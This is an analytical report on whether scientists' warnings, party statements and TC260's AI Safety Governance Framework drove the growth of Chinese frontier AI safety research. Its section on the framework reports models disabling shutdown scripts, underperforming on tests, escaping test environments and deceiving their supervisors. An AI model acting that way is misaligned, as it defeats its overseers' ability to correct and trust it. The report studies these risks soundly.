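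Senior scientists also disagreed. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research toward safety. Gao may not have changed his mind since his newspaper articles, because a catastrophe can be both possible and far off. But a student choosing a topic for the next three years could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions from Gao and Yao about whether to work on safety. In 2022, Zhang Bo had dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons and was more worried about fraud with fake videos.

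It is unclear how many senior scientists shared Yao's view. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection leaves out scientists who thought the risks were exaggerated. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who worry about threats to human existence as an influential minority. A minority that includes Yao may still be enough to make the topic respectable, even if other professors think the worry is premature.

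### Students, hiring and the choice of projects

Professors can also assign a topic to their students or hire people who already study it. If the endorsers did this, they or people who work for them should appear as last authors on safety papers.

Concordia AI's 2024 list of key groups, which is based on last authors, includes language-processing laboratories at Fudan and Tsinghua, Yang Yaodong's alignment group at Peking University, and a team at Microsoft Research Asia. It does not include BAAI or Yao's institute at Tsinghua. Ya-Qin Zhang's institute contributed at least one paper, on aligning AI agents, but is not listed either. The most famous endorsers therefore mostly did not supervise the research that Concordia counted.

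There are some later signs of a link. He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Yao's Tsinghua institute, signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai. He also leads research at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Yao is dean of that institute, which helped organize the Shanghai meeting. We would need to know when He Tianxing began working on safety, and whether Yao encouraged it, to count this as an effect of Yao's warnings.

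Huang at BAAI and Zhou at the Shanghai AI Lab both run state-backed institutes and call for more safety work. Huang has been calling for it longer, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, while the Shanghai AI Lab has one of the largest and best clusters of it in China. A director's endorsement evidently does not lead to papers unless the laboratory also assigns people and computing power to the work.

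Even in Shanghai, the safety work may have begun before the endorsement. The laboratory was already on Concordia's list of key groups in May 2024, and Zhou first appeared publicly as its director that July. He probably expanded work already under way, but his public warnings cannot have started it.

### Conferences, foreign partners and funders

Eminent scientists can get a subject onto the program at conferences, where researchers find coauthors and learn what others are doing. The BAAI conference of June 2023 was the first to devote a full day to the risks of AGI. But Concordia, which counts the papers, co-hosted that day and has also run what it describes as China's first fellowship program in AI safety, so it was also trying to increase the number of papers. Its efforts are another possible cause of the growth, and their effect is easy to mistake for that of the scientists it invited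 to speak.

Safety forums at later conferences did not grow as fast as the number of papers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, up from 15 the year before. Monthly paper output roughly doubled between 2024 and June 2025. The conference held its first plenary session on safety in 2025, after those papers had been written.

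If the dialogues led to foreign collaboration, Chinese and Western researchers who met through them should have written joint papers. Fu told Sixth Tone that he had more chances to work with foreign scholars in 2023, but he attributed this to growing attention to AI safety around the world. In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, sent a delegation to a safety seminar at Yao's College of AI at Tsinghua. This connection is more direct and may lead to joint research, but the seminar took place more than two years after the jump in Chinese papers around the end of 2023.

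The best evidence that a statement changed what people said is the spread of proposals to reserve a minimum share of AI resources for safety. Concordia AI reports that the idea of setting such a minimum for research funding was almost absent from Chinese debate before October 2023. Then Bengio, Yao and their coauthors proposed reserving a third. In late November the investor Kai-Fu Lee proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety, and Ya-Qin Zhang proposed 10 percent of capital. The idea can be traced to a recent source, which is harder to do for general worry about AI. But it spread within a small circle, and Zhang had helped to write the original proposal. There is no sign that a Chinese company or ministry adopted the one-third target. In January 2024, Sixth Tone reported that the state had yet to make a major investment in safety research, although a new grant program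 for it had been announced the month before.

### Did the work come before the signatures?

Many of the scientists who signed the statements were already working on safety. Concordia listed Yang's group at Peking University as a key group in October 2023, five months before he signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. Zeng already directed centers on AI ethics and long-term AI and served on a national AI governance committee when he published *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), a few days after the extinction statement came out.

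Other signatories had a business interest. Tian Tian, who signed in Beijing and Shanghai, runs RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

This makes it misleading to compare laboratories whose heads signed with laboratories whose heads did not. Let Y₁ be the number of safety papers a laboratory publishes if its head signs, and Y₀ the number if its head does not. Then

observed gap = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) among signers + (average Y₀ among signers − average Y₀ among the others)

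The first term is the effect of signing. The second, selection bias, is the gap that would have existed without the signatures. Suppose the signers' laboratories publish six safety papers a year and the others publish one, a gap of five. If the signers' laboratories would have published five without the signatures, signing added one paper and the other four are selection bias.

Laboratories that did little safety research before their leaders signed are more informative. The clearest example is BAAI, whose chairman, founding chairman and director all signed in Beijing, but which did not become a major producer of safety research. That counts against a strong effect on the signers' own institutions. It is weaker evidence about other institutions, because a public warning can influence a student at a university where nobody signed. If it does, comparing signers with non-signers will understate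 the effect.

The dates also make it hard to attribute the growth to the warnings. Chinese researchers produced about 6 frontier safety papers a month between April and October 2023, some 40 in total, before the first IDAIS statement could have influenced them. They might have heard Yao's earlier talks or read Gao's 2021 paper, but then those warnings took two or three years to have an effect, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime. Output didn't closely follow the later statements either. It was flat in 2024, when IDAIS met twice, more than in any other year. Output had doubled by June 2025, which is consistent with a delay of about a year, but almost any rise could be attributed to the statements if the delay could be any length.

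### Sheehan's scientists-first account

Sheehan argued in August 2024 that momentum on AI safety began among China's elite scientists and then spread to top policy circles. Some of the claims his argument depends on have better support than others.

There is good evidence that elite scientists worried before the top leadership did. Party leaders had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and the Chinese state's control over the technology. Gao and Yao were talking about machines that no one could control. Below the top leadership, it is harder to separate scientists from officials. The science ministry's expert committee called for human control of AI three months after Gao's paper, and its chair, Xue, later signed the scientists' statements.

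Sheehan also says that ChatGPT brought these concerns to public attention. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that the scientists caused the growth in research, because ChatGPT could have increased both the warnings and the papers even if no student had listened to Yao.

The scientists' standing is the best reason to think they influenced policy. Chinese technology executives are less willing or able than American ones to shape public debate about AI, which leaves more room for academics. Gao briefed Xi and other top leaders on AI in 2018. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that Chinese intellectuals can speak fairly freely until the leadership has settled on a position. Warnings from 2020 or 2021 are therefore better evidence of what scientists really thought than warnings that followed a party decision. The essay also casts doubt on the idea that the statements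 were mainly meant to impress foreigners, because many of them were speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

But the leadership does not always consult the scientists who give the warnings. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He first warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape human control.

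The weakest part of Sheehan's argument is the claim that official statements became clearer because scientists had spoken. He relies mainly on the order of events, but in October 2023 the official statement came first. MIRI dates the text of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative to October 20, and the first IDAIS statement came out on October 31, with CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. If scientists influenced the initiative, they did so through earlier warnings or private advice.

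Events a few months later are more suggestive of the scientists' influence. The October IDAIS statement recommended "red lines" that AI systems must never cross. Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, and in March the scientists presented a detailed list to senior officials in Beijing. IDAIS says the officials responded enthusiastically. Li may have taken the idea from the scientists, but "red line" is also a stock phrase in Chinese politics, and the report of enthusiasm comes from the organizers.

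Even if Sheehan is right about policy, his account does not explain the growth in papers. He says the research increased alongside the statements, but does not claim that the statements caused it. Researchers could also have influenced their seniors. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told Sixth Tone that some of the momentum came from laboratories and researchers who were starting to work on safety. Some younger researchers may have taken up the subject before the heads of their institutes did. Such influence cannot explain Yao's remarks in 2020, when there was little safety research in China, but it could explain why more senior scientists joined him after 2023.

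## Two statements from the top leadership: the 2023 governance initiative and the 2024 Third Plenum

Senior scientists can make a subject respectable, but the party-state pays most of the people who might study it and decides whether doing so is politically safe. Its two best-known statements on AI safety are Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Third Plenum decision of July 2024. The initiative has a few lines about keeping AI under human control, and the decision has half a sentence about overseeing AI safety.

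### An initiative for foreign governments

Xi announced the initiative on October 18, 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later.

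One paragraph of the 2023 initiative directly concerns laboratories. It calls for "R&D entities" to make AI easier to explain and predict, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes testing AI systems and managing them according to risk. Researchers could take topics from this paragraph, including interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. But the initiative does not define human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology.

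Most of the text is about relations between states. It opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, presumably meaning American limits on chip exports. It also calls for a larger role for developing countries and supports UN talks on an international body to govern AI. Zhang (2023) sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General with *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The state-run Global Times later reported Chinese officials' claims that many countries were eager to cooperate. The officials were evidently trying to win foreign support, and any effect on Chinese laboratories would have been a side effect.

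The phrase about human control was not new either. AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) records that Zhang Jun, the ambassador who signed the letter, had stressed human control of AI at the UN Security Council three months earlier. The science ministry's expert committee had used nearly the same words in 2021. In October 2023, however, the phrase came from a higher-ranking speaker. Sheehan considers this important because the phrase was now a principle of the top leadership and no longer the view of one ministry.

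Officials began to apply the initiative within China. In early November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration suggested using it to guide technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Gao also suggested organizing "research activities" on the initiative at major events, which seems to have meant studying the text, not running experiments on models. In September 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework to help implement the initiative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a state think tank's report on managing AI risk, opens by citing Xi's proposal.

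So the initiative reached people who write standards and policy reports, but it is less clear whether it reached those who train and test models. Even a technical paper that cited it would be weak evidence of its influence, since Chinese authors often mention a leader's words when introducing work they would have done anyway.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration, which China and 28 other parties signed in early November, is closer to frontier AI safety research because it deals specifically with the risks of the most capable models. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher, represented China at the British summit.

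Sheehan gives two reasons not to read too much into this. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Chinese officials had also often worried that other countries would exclude China from international rule-making on AI, so they had reason to attend whether or not they shared the concerns about extreme risks.

The officials' motives may not have mattered much to researchers. A professor who wanted to study deceptive models could now point out that the government had signed a document about frontier risks. The science ministry, which runs some of China's national research programs, was the signatory. Signing the document could plausibly have affected research in this way, but there is no record of a laboratory changing its plans because of it.

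### Half a sentence on AI safety

The Third Plenum met from July 15 to 18, 2024. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes its decision as a 50-page document with 300 reform measures, all due by 2029. In the official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), one of these measures is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security", so "AI security" would also be correct.

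The AI safety clause is in Article 51, on public security, within the part of the decision on national security. The same article covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. Generative AI appears separately in Article 40, in the part on culture, next to the management of online media and public opinion. Sheehan concludes from this separation that the AI safety clause is not about chatbot output. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), he added that some of the follow-up documents used terms that had previously referred to large industrial accidents. He called the clause the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level document.

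Sheehan is probably right that the leaders had more than censorship in mind, but the position of the clause does not show that they were worried about machines escaping human control. An official in charge of public safety might think first of self-driving cars or AI in a power grid. The clause is also in the same sentence as a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so the leaders may also have meant protecting AI systems from hackers.

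### Three official readings

The party's publishers soon produced a guide to the decision, which is available in English as CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution of the Third Plenum*. Question 97 is about why China needs to regulate AI safety. The guide first cites AI's rapid development, which could change employment, infringe on privacy, and upset law, ethics and the norms of international relations. It then argues that high-quality economic growth requires governing AI while developing it, because a disruptive technology may have risks that are hard to predict. Finally, it notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain have all acted on AI safety, and says that China should help to lead global governance.

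This answer contains no mention of loss of control and no request for technical work on making models safe, though the phrase about unpredictable risks is broad enough to allow for both. The argument about foreign governments suggests that the clause also had a diplomatic purpose, much like the 2023 initiative.

An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, addressed frontier AI safety research much more directly. Sheehan reports that it stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology", including ways to keep general-purpose models safe and controllable. Of the three texts, it would have been the most useful to a laboratory looking for guidance, but it had the least authority, because a newspaper article does not bind anyone and the decision itself contains none of these details.

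The head of the internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, gave a narrower interpretation in an interview on August 12. According to Concordia AI, he discussed standards for safety testing and emergency response, and the need to prevent false content, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information. He also wanted China to develop its own large models and more computing power. His agency supervises chatbots, so his view probably influenced companies more than the newspaper article did.

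The clause may have reached more researchers because its wording was vague. People working on deception, data protection or cyberattacks could all cite it to support their plans, whether or not their work concerned severe risks.

### From the leadership to the laboratory

Article 60 of the decision requires departments to set tasks and timelines for the reforms, and provides for inspections of the results. Officials therefore have reason to write AI safety into their plans, even if they have no personal interest in it. Ng mentions that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited official materials on the decision, so officials also have reason to study the details.

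From there, a ministry or a funding body can add the topic to its grant guidelines. Professors apply, and those who win grants hire students and buy computing time. City governments can set up their own programs. The times below are rough, and those for grants, research and training are assumptions.

| Step | Likely time | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials explain the text | Weeks | Zhuang's interview came about three weeks after the decision's publication |
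| An agency writes a plan or standard | 6 to 12 months | TC260's framework came 11 months after the initiative |
| A funder invites, reviews and pays grants | About 12 months | Many grant programs run once a year |
| A team does the research and posts a paper | 6 to 24 months | Simple attacks on chatbots are quick; new methods and large tests take longer |
| A new specialist completes a doctorate | 4 years or more | Length of doctoral training |

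If each step has to wait for the one before, it takes about two to four years to get from an official text to a paper funded by a new grant, even without training new specialists. Papers that resulted from the plenum in this way would appear between mid-2026 and mid-2028, and those from the 2023 initiative would start to appear in late 2025. New grants that followed the plenum can therefore explain little or none of the rise to 57 papers in April 2026.

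A researcher who already has a salary and some computing power can move faster, changing topics without waiting for a grant, and might have a paper ready in three to nine months. For example, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, by the economists Zhang and Li (2025), appeared six months after the plenum, in a journal section devoted to studying the plenum's decision. The grant behind it was for research on global innovation chains, and the grant number suggests that it dates from 2019. The economists did not have to wait for AI safety funding, but they were writing about policy, which requires no experiments.

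Some local governments acted too soon to have been following the published decision. Concordia AI reports that Beijing released a plan for AI applications on July 26, days after the decision came out, and that the plan included a paragraph on safety testing and checking the ethical alignment of models. On September 3 the city set up the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who signed several of the scientists' statements. Shanghai had opened a similar laboratory on July 8, a week before the plenum met. Party decisions take months to draft, so local officials may have known roughly what was coming, but they may also have acted for their own reasons.

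A new institution does not necessarily mean new research. On October 3, 2024, a month after the Beijing institute opened, its name appeared on a preprint about defending models against jailbreaks. The work almost certainly began before the institute existed, but in a list of papers by institution it would still look like a result of the city's decision.

### How far publications lag behind policy

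Min and colleagues, who compared Chinese and American AI papers from 2000 to 2019, warn against linking growth in output directly to the dates of policy statements. They write that production "will lag policy investment by quite a few years", but they mention this only in passing and did not measure the delay.

Their own data support the warning. Among AI papers whose authors all came from one country, China overtook the United States in 2014. The State Council, China's cabinet, did not publish the first national plan specifically for AI until 2017. Anyone who started the graph in 2017 might have credited the plan with a lead China already had.

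A delay of several years makes sense for money that builds institutes and trains students, but it may be too long for frontier AI safety, where many authors were already computer scientists and only had to change topics. The length of the delay affects which policy looks responsible. If it is three years, neither the initiative nor the plenum could explain any of the growth up to April 2026. If it is a little over two years, the early 2024 jump would fit the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms better than anything from 2023. If it is three to nine months, both the initiative and the plenum could have contributed. Without a separate estimate of the delay, it is easy to choose one that fits the preferred explanation.

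### The initiative and the events of October 2023

The dates are too close together to separate the initiative's effect from that of the scientists' warnings. Xi announced the initiative on October 18, 2023. The paper on extreme AI risks by Bengio, Yao and their colleagues came out on October 24, according to Asia News Network's *AI for good*, and the first IDAIS statement on October 31. China signed the Bletchley Declaration soon after. The Asia News Network commentary describes the ideas in the scientists' paper as "echoed in the Initiative", but the initiative came out six days before the paper.

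Suppose each event led some researchers to write papers, which appeared three to nine months later. Papers responding to the initiative would have appeared from January 18 to July 18, 2024, and papers responding to the scientists from January 24 to July 24. The two periods overlap almost completely, so even a daily count of papers could not separate the effects of the two events. The British summit may also have influenced the timing of both events, since governments and scientists who wanted to be heard there had reason to publish beforehand.

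The monthly counts do not suggest that these events together had a strong and rapid effect. Chinese output jumped around the turn of the year, too soon for most of the increase to be a response to them. Most responses should have appeared in the spring and summer, so a strong effect would have kept the count climbing. Instead, it stayed at about 18 papers a month for the rest of the year. The initiative may still have encouraged some of these papers.

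### The plenum and the growth after 2024

The plenum cannot have started the growth. By early 2024, months before it met, Chinese researchers were already publishing 17 or 18 frontier safety papers a month, more than twice the 2023 average.

The plenum could have caused some of the later growth. Output was still flat in December 2024, five months after the plenum, but reached 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The doubling in the first half of 2025 came about when researchers who had changed topics after the plenum would have been finishing their papers. But safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences also doubled from 2024 to 2025, so the Chinese increase could have happened without the plenum. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show a much larger Chinese gain, which, if real, would fit a response to the plenum.

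Wu Shizhong, a former head of the agency that protects state secrets, gave a different explanation at the time. On July 31, 2024, days after the decision came out, he spoke about AI safety research, based on an analysis of preprints. According to Concordia AI, he thought safety research was far behind other AI research but had become more popular since ChatGPT. He dated the rise to an American product, although the talk was an obvious opportunity to credit the party.

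The plenum may have mattered more for keeping researchers in the field. People who took up safety in 2023, when chatbots were new, needed reasons to continue after the novelty faded. Some had grants to renew or students to place in jobs. They could infer from a clause in a decision that runs to 2029 that the subject would probably remain acceptable for years. The clause would also have reassured university leaders who wondered whether research on uncontrollable AI might look like criticism of a technology the party was promoting. If output would otherwise have fallen in 2025, the plenum had an effect, even though it would not show up as a jump.

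### Later signals

The leadership returned to AI safety several times after the plenum. In early 2025 one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. In April the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary called for better laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It gave at least as much attention to making China self-reliant in chips and software.

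In October 2025 the party's proposal for the next five-year plan called for strengthening AI governance and improving the relevant laws, policies and ethical guidelines, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. Later that month China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a new article in the law commits the state to supporting AI research and development, supplying data and computing power, and improving risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The article has the force of law, unlike the speeches and party documents, but it promises support for AI research in general, so a laboratory that builds larger models could benefit as much as one that tests them for deception.

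The government was in less of a hurry to pass a separate AI law. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led the drafting of one proposal for such a law, argued in two newspaper essays that China was instead moving toward updating many existing laws (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #21*). The revised Cybersecurity Law fits that approach.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 raised the subject's political standing further; Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference the year before. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's collection, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had used the phrase at a Politburo session in January, but about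 future technologies in general. Arcesati is unsure whether China's leaders are worried about alignment in the sense safety researchers use. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, thinks the change in tone reflects the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged behind American ones, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, the problem is more urgent, and foreign governments expect China to have a position on it. If Lu is right, better Chinese models are a confounder. They give leaders a reason to talk about safety and give researchers more capable systems to study, with more worrying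 behavior to find. Speeches and papers would increase together even if researchers ignored the speeches.

### Instructions and money

The instructions became somewhat more detailed after the plenum. The 2024 decision called only for oversight systems, while the April 2025 summary listed monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's 2026 speech repeated almost the same list. These are mainly tasks for government agencies, but an agency cannot monitor models for dangerous behavior until someone has developed the tests. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another of DigiChina's contributors, expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Both would create work for safety researchers.

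None of the later statements announced money for safety research. The specific pledges in Xi's speech were for developing countries: 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, centers for AI applications with several regional organizations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The state may still have funded safety research, because Chinese leaders rarely announce research budgets in such speeches and usually leave that to ministries and funding bodies.

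The speech came three months after Concordia counted 57 papers in a month, so it cannot have caused the growth up to that point. Researchers who changed topics because of it would finish their first papers between about October 2026 and April 2027. If it leads to new grants, most of the resulting papers will appear in the second half of 2028 or later.

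## The AI Safety Governance Framework and company practice

Xi can tell developers to keep AI under human control, but much of the work of deciding how a company would show that it has done so falls to TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 is under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Every September since 2024, during China's cybersecurity week, it has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Each version lists risks and countermeasures, with advice for developers, service providers and users. If official signals steer researchers toward particular topics, the framework's effect should be easier to detect than the effect of half a sentence in a party decision, because the framework is more detailed.

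### How guidance can create research

The framework is not law, so a company can ignore it without penalty, whereas the security assessment for public chatbots is mandatory. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons to follow the framework anyway. Regulators can judge a company against it, and customers may trust a company that complies.

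TC260 can also turn parts of the framework into technical standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework with the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster. Four months after the framework's first version, TC260 circulated a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

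Writing such standards can require new research. Suppose a drafting group wants a standard for the risk that a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The group has to decide which questions to put to the model, how to compare amateurs with and without the model, and what score is too high. Few of these issues are settled, so the group needs people who can build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and check that they measure real danger. Laboratories have a good reason to join, because a benchmark included in a standard gains users throughout the industry. The acknowledgments in version 2.0 include research laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. A scientist, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

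Some of the demand is explicit in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It has a section on advancing explainability research, calls for reliable alignment algorithms from developers, and recommends training top AI safety specialists, but it provides no budget for any of these.

The standards that TC260 finished first did not focus on frontier risks. The rules on labeling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. The April 2025 standard for chatbots is mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. A guide to emergency response, which followed in September, sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but Concordia AI noted that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. A researcher who wanted to help TC260 in 2025 would therefore have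 found more to do on content filters than on deceptive models.

### Three versions

The framework included loss of control from the start, as the last of 26 risks. TC260 wrote in 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It assigned this risk a modest countermeasure, calling for efficient emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors.

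In version 2.0 of the framework, issued in 2025, TC260 added the possibility that an AI could suddenly become much more intelligent and then start seeking power. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The new version recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

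TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that have already disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately done badly on tests, or broken out of a test environment into real external systems. Its preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether they are losing control of the pace. It also commits China to studying shared rules for "catastrophic risks". Version 3.0 mostly added evidence and detail about loss of control, though Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes the topic as new to this version.

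The framework's treatment of biological misuse changed less in the second version than commentary might suggest. Version 1.0, from 2024, had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make and use biological weapons. It also proposed keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, in almost the same words that Sheehan and Singer quote from the second version. They rightly find a deeper discussion in that version, including the concern that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge when a model retrieves outside documents. The regulator's interest continued, and days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology, along with loss of control.

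The treatment of open-weight models changed most. In 2024 TC260 recommended open-source release as a way to secure the supply of AI technology. The closest it came to a warning was noting that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products built on it. A year later it warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only countermeasure was to assess flaws in foundation models more thoroughly. Version 3.0, which is more technical, states that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also criticized closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them.

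The same balance appears in Xi's July speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the speech encouraged open source but also demanded security and control, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to combine them.

### A test by topic

If the framework drives research, Chinese papers should grow faster on risks that a new version adds than on risks it leaves out. Some risks become popular everywhere at the same time, so the comparison also needs foreign papers. Let each letter be a growth factor, the number of papers after a version's release divided by the number before it:

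E = (Cₙ / Cₒ) / (Wₙ / Wₒ)

C stands for China, W for the rest of the world, n for the newly named risks and o for the omitted ones. Suppose the number of Chinese papers triples on the named risks and doubles on the omitted ones, while the number of foreign papers grows to 2.5 times its earlier level on the named risks and also doubles on the omitted ones. The ratio of growth on named risks to growth on omitted ones is then 1.5 for China and 1.25 for the rest of the world. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an E of 1.2, so China would have 20 percent more papers on the named risks than expected from the other three trends.

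An E above 1 would not be enough to show that the framework influenced research. TC260 may add a risk because its advisers know that Chinese laboratories are already working on it, so someone would have to check that papers on that risk were not already increasing faster than other safety papers before the release. Even if E were 1, the framework might have encouraged safety research in general, including on subjects it never mentions, which the comparison would miss.

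Version 1.0 is a poor subject for the test because its 26 risks, which range from hallucination to the theft of model files, leave few omitted topics to compare. The best candidate is deception by models, which TC260 did not list in 2024. The new material in version 3.0 is better suited to the test. If researchers need three to nine months to change topics and finish a paper, the first responses should appear between mid-December 2026 and mid-June 2027. Concordia's database sorts papers by topic, so someone could use it for the Chinese half of the count.

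Without counts by topic, only the monthly totals can be used. Assuming the same delay, responses to version 1.0 would have appeared between December 2024 and June 2025, when Chinese output doubled. This is the framework's closest match in timing, but the doubling also fits the Third Plenum, held two months before version 1.0, and the worldwide rise.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025, between the counts of June 2025 and April 2026. Two counts are too few to tell whether growth changed that September. Version 3.0 came out five months after the latest count.

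### Which came first

Chinese scientists had taken up most of the severe risks before TC260 listed them. Huang Tiejun and Wen Gao wrote about uncontrollable AI and the need for interpretable models in 2021, three years before version 1.0 of the framework. Concordia AI's survey of May 2024 had a category for cyberattacks and misuse in science. The issue of Concordia AI's newsletter that reported on version 1.0 also covered recent Chinese papers on the risks of language models in science and on "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model misleads the weaker one that supervises it. The researchers had almost certainly chosen these topics before they could read the framework.

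Deception is the most informative case because Chinese researchers kept studying it even though version 1.0 had left it out. By late 2025, a group led by Peking University had written a paper on the risks of deception and how to control them, with two Concordia staff members among the contributors. The following September, TC260 described models that deceive their testers and hide their abilities, so in this case the framework seems to have followed the research.

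TC260 more or less acknowledges this. Version 3.0 attributes its examples of models resisting shutdown and gaming tests to industry reports, and its examples of autonomous cyberattacks to research and testing. Much of that work was probably foreign. Chinese researchers had also produced something close to a model for the committee. In July 2025, two months before version 2.0, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a risk management framework with warning levels and firm limits for cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The tests the framework recommends for biological risk include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both from American groups, so borrowed benchmarks could meet at least some of the demand.

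Early papers show that the framework did not start these lines of research, but it may have made them larger. For example, a topic could have grown from five specialists in 2024 to fifty by 2026 partly because TC260 made it useful to regulators. PACEbench, a test of how well models carry out cyberattacks, could be one such case. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published it about a year after version 1.0 of the framework listed AI-assisted cyberattacks. But they gave a scientific reason for creating it, saying that existing tests were too easy or artificial. Their tasks included several machines, uncertain targets and working defenses, and none of the seven models they tested got past the defenses.

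Citations would help show whether the framework had any influence, and the clearest examples are in policy research. Zhang and colleagues rely on the framework throughout their argument that regulators should make developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of language models into "inherent" and "application" risks, the same two headings that TC260 used in 2024. Its coauthors include Fang Binxing, who was among the early voices on extreme AI risks. The shared headings suggest influence, but these papers classify risks and propose rules, whereas most of the work Concordia counts tests models or finds ways to make them safer.

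A technical paper would be more convincing evidence that the framework influenced research if the team had built its tests around the framework's categories, or had chosen a threshold because a drafting group needed one. A citation in the introduction would not be enough to show that influence.

### Tests and promises in industry

The companies had a more direct reason than professors to pay attention to TC260. In December 2024, three months after version 1.0 of the framework, 17 of them signed the safety commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterward, including with red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment checks. In July 2025, the alliance added stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" to the commitments, and five more companies signed.

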